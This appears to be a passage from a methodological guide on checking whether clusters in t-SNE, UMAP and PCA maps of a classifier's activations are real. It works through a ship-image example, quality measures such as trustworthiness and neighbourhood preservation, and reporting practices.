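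A pattern can appear in every run and still come from noise. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. But on points from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, the maps hardly changed, and all showed the same dense and sparse areas, which came from noise. Part of the reason may be that UMAP normally computes its starting positions from the data, so every run starts with the same noise.

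Their remedy is to change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patterns with little effect on most measures of map quality. But in a layer of 512 neurons, noise at 5% of each neuron's standard deviation changes a typical squared distance by less than 1%, so leaving out images is probably the stricter test. The researcher could draw ten maps, each from a random 90% of the images. If the blue cluster joins the orange one whenever a few particular ships are missing, the split depends on those ships and is weak evidence about the class as a whole.

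Nylund and colleagues also combine the runs into one map. They align the maps by rotating, flipping and rescaling them, then take the median position of each point. If a ship jumps between two clusters, an average would put it in the gap between them, where no run had placed it. They draw an ellipse around each point to show how far it moved between runs, which makes the unstable ships easy to find.

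### Looking for the split with PCA

A PCA map of all ten classes may not show a split within the ship class, so the researcher runs PCA on the ships alone. If two separate clouds appear, the gap also exists in the original activations, since a projection never lengthens a distance.

If no gap appears, the reading may still be right, because the difference may lie along a later principal component. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) gives an example from another kind of data, in which t-SNE split a class called "abnormal" into two dense regions. A PCA plot with the sixth component as its horizontal axis showed one large region and two small ones. Both plots indicated that the class was not a single cluster, but they differed in the number of parts.

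Searching through dozens of components for one with two peaks is risky, because one may look that way by chance. A better choice is the line through the average activation vectors of the orange and blue ships, but the researcher has to compute this line from one half of the ships and plot the other half along it. Suppose the ships really form one round cloud in 512 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, and someone divides them at random into 300 and 200. The two averages still differ by chance, typically by

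$$\sqrt{512\left(\tfrac{1}{300}+\tfrac{1}{200}\right)} \approx 2.1$$

The two random groups would therefore look about two standard deviations apart along the line through their averages. Ships not used to choose the line would show no such difference on average.

In the example, a histogram of the other half has two peaks with a deep dip between them. A single broad peak would have seriously weakened the first claim, because it would suggest that t-SNE had split a continuous range of ships in two.

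### Clustering the activations

De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering the coordinates of a two-dimensional map, so the researcher goes back to the 512 numbers per ship.

The first check is to find each ship's ten nearest other ships in the full activations and count how many have the other colour. If the boundary between orange and blue were unrelated to the activations, about 48% of these neighbours would have the other colour, and a figure near that would overturn the reading. In the example, the figure is 4%. The histogram is still needed because a long continuous cloud cut across the middle would also give a low figure.

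The researcher then runs k-means on the ships with $k = 2$ and compares the result with the colours. Agreement supports the reading, but k-means would return two clusters from any data, so the silhouette score of the division needs a baseline. One option is to generate 500 artificial vectors from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and covariance as the ships, and divide them in the same way. If the real ships score 0.16 and the artificial ones 0.05, the ships are more clustered than a single cloud of that shape. If both score 0.05, the k-means result is no evidence of two groups. Disagreement between k-means and the colours is harder to interpret because k-means often misses small groups, so a second clustering algorithm is worth trying before giving up the reading.

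### Finding an explanation

The checks so far test only whether two groups exist. To learn what separates them, the researcher picks 40 ship pictures at random from each cluster, removes the colours, shuffles the pictures and asks a colleague to sort them into harbour and open sea. Random selection matters because the pictures that first caught someone's eye may not be typical. If the colleague's piles match the clusters no better than chance, the harbour explanation fails, although the groups may still differ in something people don't notice, such as image compression.

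The next step is to colour the ships by other recorded properties, such as brightness, image size, source website and date. In the example, brightness varies smoothly within both clusters and doesn't separate them, but the source website nearly does. About 85% of the ships in the smaller cluster come from website A, compared with 20% in the larger one. Website A may have more harbour pictures, or it may process its images in a way that the network picks up. The map doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

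Someone who tests 20 unrelated properties at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look related to the clusters by chance. An explanation found by trying many properties therefore needs to be checked on new images.

### Testing it on new images

The researcher collects 200 new ship photographs, 50 for each combination of setting and website, and records the setting before running the network. To avoid placing new dots on the old map, the researcher assigns each new ship to whichever of the two old clusters has the closer average, measured in the full activations. The table shows how many of each 50 ships are assigned to the smaller cluster.

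| New photographs | Expected if setting matters | Expected if website matters | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, website A | Most | Most | 47 |
| Harbour, website B | Most | Few | 42 |
| Open sea, website A | Few | Most | 7 |
| Open sea, website B | Few | Few | 3 |

In the middle two rows, harbour pictures from website B mostly fall in the smaller cluster and open-sea pictures from website A mostly don't, so the setting explains the split much better than the website does. If those results had been reversed, the harbour explanation would have been wrong, but the map would still have shown two clusters.

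Running the same ship images through an untrained copy of the network would show whether training produced the split. Testing whether the classifier uses the setting to recognise ships would require changing the images or activations and checking how its predictions change.

### Measuring the quality of a map

The ship check concerns one pattern. Other measures describe how well a whole map represents the layer. The most direct is the share of nearest neighbours that the map preserves:

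$$Q(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $A_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images nearest to image $i$ in the activations, and $M_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest on the map. Unlike neighbourhood hit, this measure doesn't use class labels.

Dots scattered at random would score $k/(n-1)$ on average. With 5,000 images and 10 neighbours, that is $10/4{,}999$, or 0.2%. A map that scores 40% is therefore about 200 times better than chance, but on average six of an image's 10 original neighbours are still missing from the 10 dots nearest to it.

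The chance level grows with $k$. With 1,000 neighbours it is already 20%, so a score of 40% is much less impressive. De Bodt and colleagues correct for this by rescaling:

$$R(k) = \frac{(n-1)\,Q(k) - k}{n-1-k}$$

On this scale, a map that does no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. A raw score of 40% becomes 0.40 for 10 neighbours but 0.25 for 1,000.

Trustworthiness and continuity also take into account how badly the map misplaces an image. Trustworthiness looks for false neighbours, images that are close on the map but not in the layer. If $F_k(i)$ is the set of false neighbours of image $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of image $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the activations (1 for the nearest), then

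$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\sum_{j\in F_k(i)}(r_{ij}-k)$$

When trustworthiness is computed over 10 neighbours, a false neighbour that is really the 11th nearest in the layer adds 1 to the penalty, and one that is really the 2,000th adds 1,990. Continuity swaps the roles of map and layer, so it penalises true neighbours that the map has separated. Continuity falls when the map splits one group in two, and trustworthiness falls when it puts two groups on top of each other.

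It is easy to score highly on either measure. Suppose that, in the map that keeps 40% of neighbours, each dot's six false neighbours rank about 100th nearest in the original activations. The penalty is $6 \times 90 = 540$ per image, out of a possible 49,845, so trustworthiness is 0.99. A random map would score about 0.5. A map can therefore have a trustworthiness of 0.99 when most of each dot's immediate neighbours are wrong, as long as the dots are in the right area.

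The usual way to check distances is to correlate those in the layer with those on the map. By this measure, PCA beat t-SNE on all four of de Bodt and colleagues' datasets. But they also computed $\sigma$-distortion, which measures how much the ratio of map distance to original distance varies, so lower is better. By this measure, t-SNE beat PCA on all four datasets. On the mouse brain cells, for example, t-SNE scored 0.19 and PCA 0.34. A likely reason is that PCA puts some distant points at almost the same spot, which makes the ratio for those pairs nearly zero but may not affect the correlation much. So the common claim that PCA preserves distances better depends partly on the measure.

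None of these measures has a general threshold that separates good maps from bad ones, because the best score a flat map of the same data could reach is usually unknown. They work best for comparing maps of the same activations. The measure should also suit the question. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers on the reliability of such maps, recommends measures designed for clusters when the reader wants to identify clusters. Two such measures are steadiness, which is low if clusters on the map don't exist in the data, and cohesiveness, which is low if the map breaks up clusters that exist in the data.

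### Why an expected cluster is missing

Someone who expected one ship cluster but sees several might ask whether t-SNE created the split or whether it was already in the activations. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, examine the neighbour relations that t-SNE computes before it arranges the dots, treating them as a network of links between images. For t-SNE, they keep the strongest links that together make up 90% of the total neighbour probability.

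Precision is the share of an image's link weight that goes to images with its own label. If a ship has links to other ships with a total weight of 0.9 and to trucks with a total weight of 0.1, its precision is 90%. Recall measures whether the images of a class are connected to one another:

$$\text{recall}_\alpha = \frac{L}{L + \alpha\,U + (1-\alpha)\,S}$$

$L$ is the number of same-label images with a direct link to the image, $U$ is the number without one, and $S$ is the number that can't be reached even by a chain of links through images of the same class. The user chooses $\alpha$ between 0, which requires only that the class be connected, and 1, which requires direct links between all its members.

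Suppose a ship in the cluster of 300 has direct links to 60 other ships. If no chain of links leads to the 200 ships in the other cluster, recall at $\alpha = 0$ is $60/(60+200)$, or 23%, and the split existed before t-SNE placed the dots. If chains lead to every ship, recall is 100%, and t-SNE's arrangement of the dots may have produced the split. But one stray link between the clusters is enough to raise recall from 23% to 100%, so counting the links between them is also worthwhile.

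Van der Hoorn and colleagues found a clear artifact in one UMAP map when working with data on brain fibres. A second class cut a small class in two on the map, although recall for the small class was very high. Another run with the same settings showed the small class in one piece.

They also use the two scores to choose a perplexity. In the same data of 19,029 fibres in eight classes, the default of 30 broke classes into many fragments, and their search suggested 606. No single perplexity suited every class, because one class needed 1,331 to hold together, and at that value other classes no longer separated well.

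If a researcher picks the perplexity that best groups points by label, a match between clusters and labels on the map is no longer independent evidence. In the ship example, raising the perplexity until the ships merged would hide a real difference between harbour and open sea.

Scores that use labels have a more general weakness, because they assume that each class should form one cluster. In recordings of six human activities, van der Hoorn and colleagues found that only one class separated from the rest, with 97% precision. The other five formed two mixed groups, so the data seemed to have three clusters. A low silhouette score for the six labels could result from a poor map, wrong settings or labels that don't correspond to groups in the data, and the score alone can't be used to tell which. A high score is also ambiguous, because exaggerated gaps between classes raise it. *Visualizing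 Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) also warns that cluster separation is not a reliable measure of a map's quality.

### How people read the maps

User studies suggest that readers do some tasks well and are easily misled in others. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how well people performed specific tasks using maps from different methods. According to Jeon and colleagues' review of 136 papers, participants identified clusters and outliers best on t-SNE and UMAP maps, but compared cluster densities and the distances between clusters better with methods like PCA. These results measure how well people used the maps on average, so they don't show that any particular cluster is real.

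People's preferences are a less reliable guide. Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, found that people choosing a map for analysis tend to favour visually striking maps over faithful ones. The bias was stronger when colours showed the class labels and when people had less time to look. A researcher can guard against it by choosing the settings from uncoloured maps or before drawing any maps.

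De Bodt and colleagues report that a 2012 study found that novices preferred maps with gradual structure, while experts changed their preference to suit the dataset. They consider user studies too rare and want larger ones that give participants a specific question to answer.

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretation was common. Researchers often used a map first to confirm something they already knew and then to look for something new. With a classifier, a map that shows the ten classes correctly gives little support to the two groups it shows among the ships, because large differences between classes are much easier to map than a small difference within one.

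### What to report with a published map

De Bodt and colleagues list 20 recommendations for making and publishing maps. For a classifier, the most important one at publication is to describe the search as well as the result. If the researcher tried six perplexities and the ships split in four of the six maps, readers should know that and ideally see one of the other two in a supplement. A paper that relies heavily on a map should also report a quality measure, such as the share of neighbours preserved, or the explained variance for PCA.

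Several of their recommendations concern the drawing:

- Use the same scale on both axes, which plotting software often doesn't do by default.
- Draw the points in random order, or the class drawn last will cover the others. Small, partly transparent dots also help.
- Choose colours that colour-blind readers can distinguish, and use a continuous colour scale for quantities such as brightness.
- On a PCA map, label each axis with its component and explained variance.

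They also ask for software versions and settings. A map of activations needs some further details that a general guide doesn't cover, since the same network can produce many different tables of numbers. For the ships, a sufficient note might read:

> This map shows 5,000 test images, 500 per class, using activations from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 (512 values after averaging over positions, unscaled). We made it with openTSNE 1.0.2 at perplexity 30, starting from a PCA layout and without reducing the activations' dimensions first. The map preserves 40% of each image's ten nearest neighbours. The two ship clusters also appeared in ten runs from random starts and at perplexities of 10 and 100. We chose the harbour explanation after viewing this map and tested it on 200 new photographs. Distances between clusters are not meaningful.
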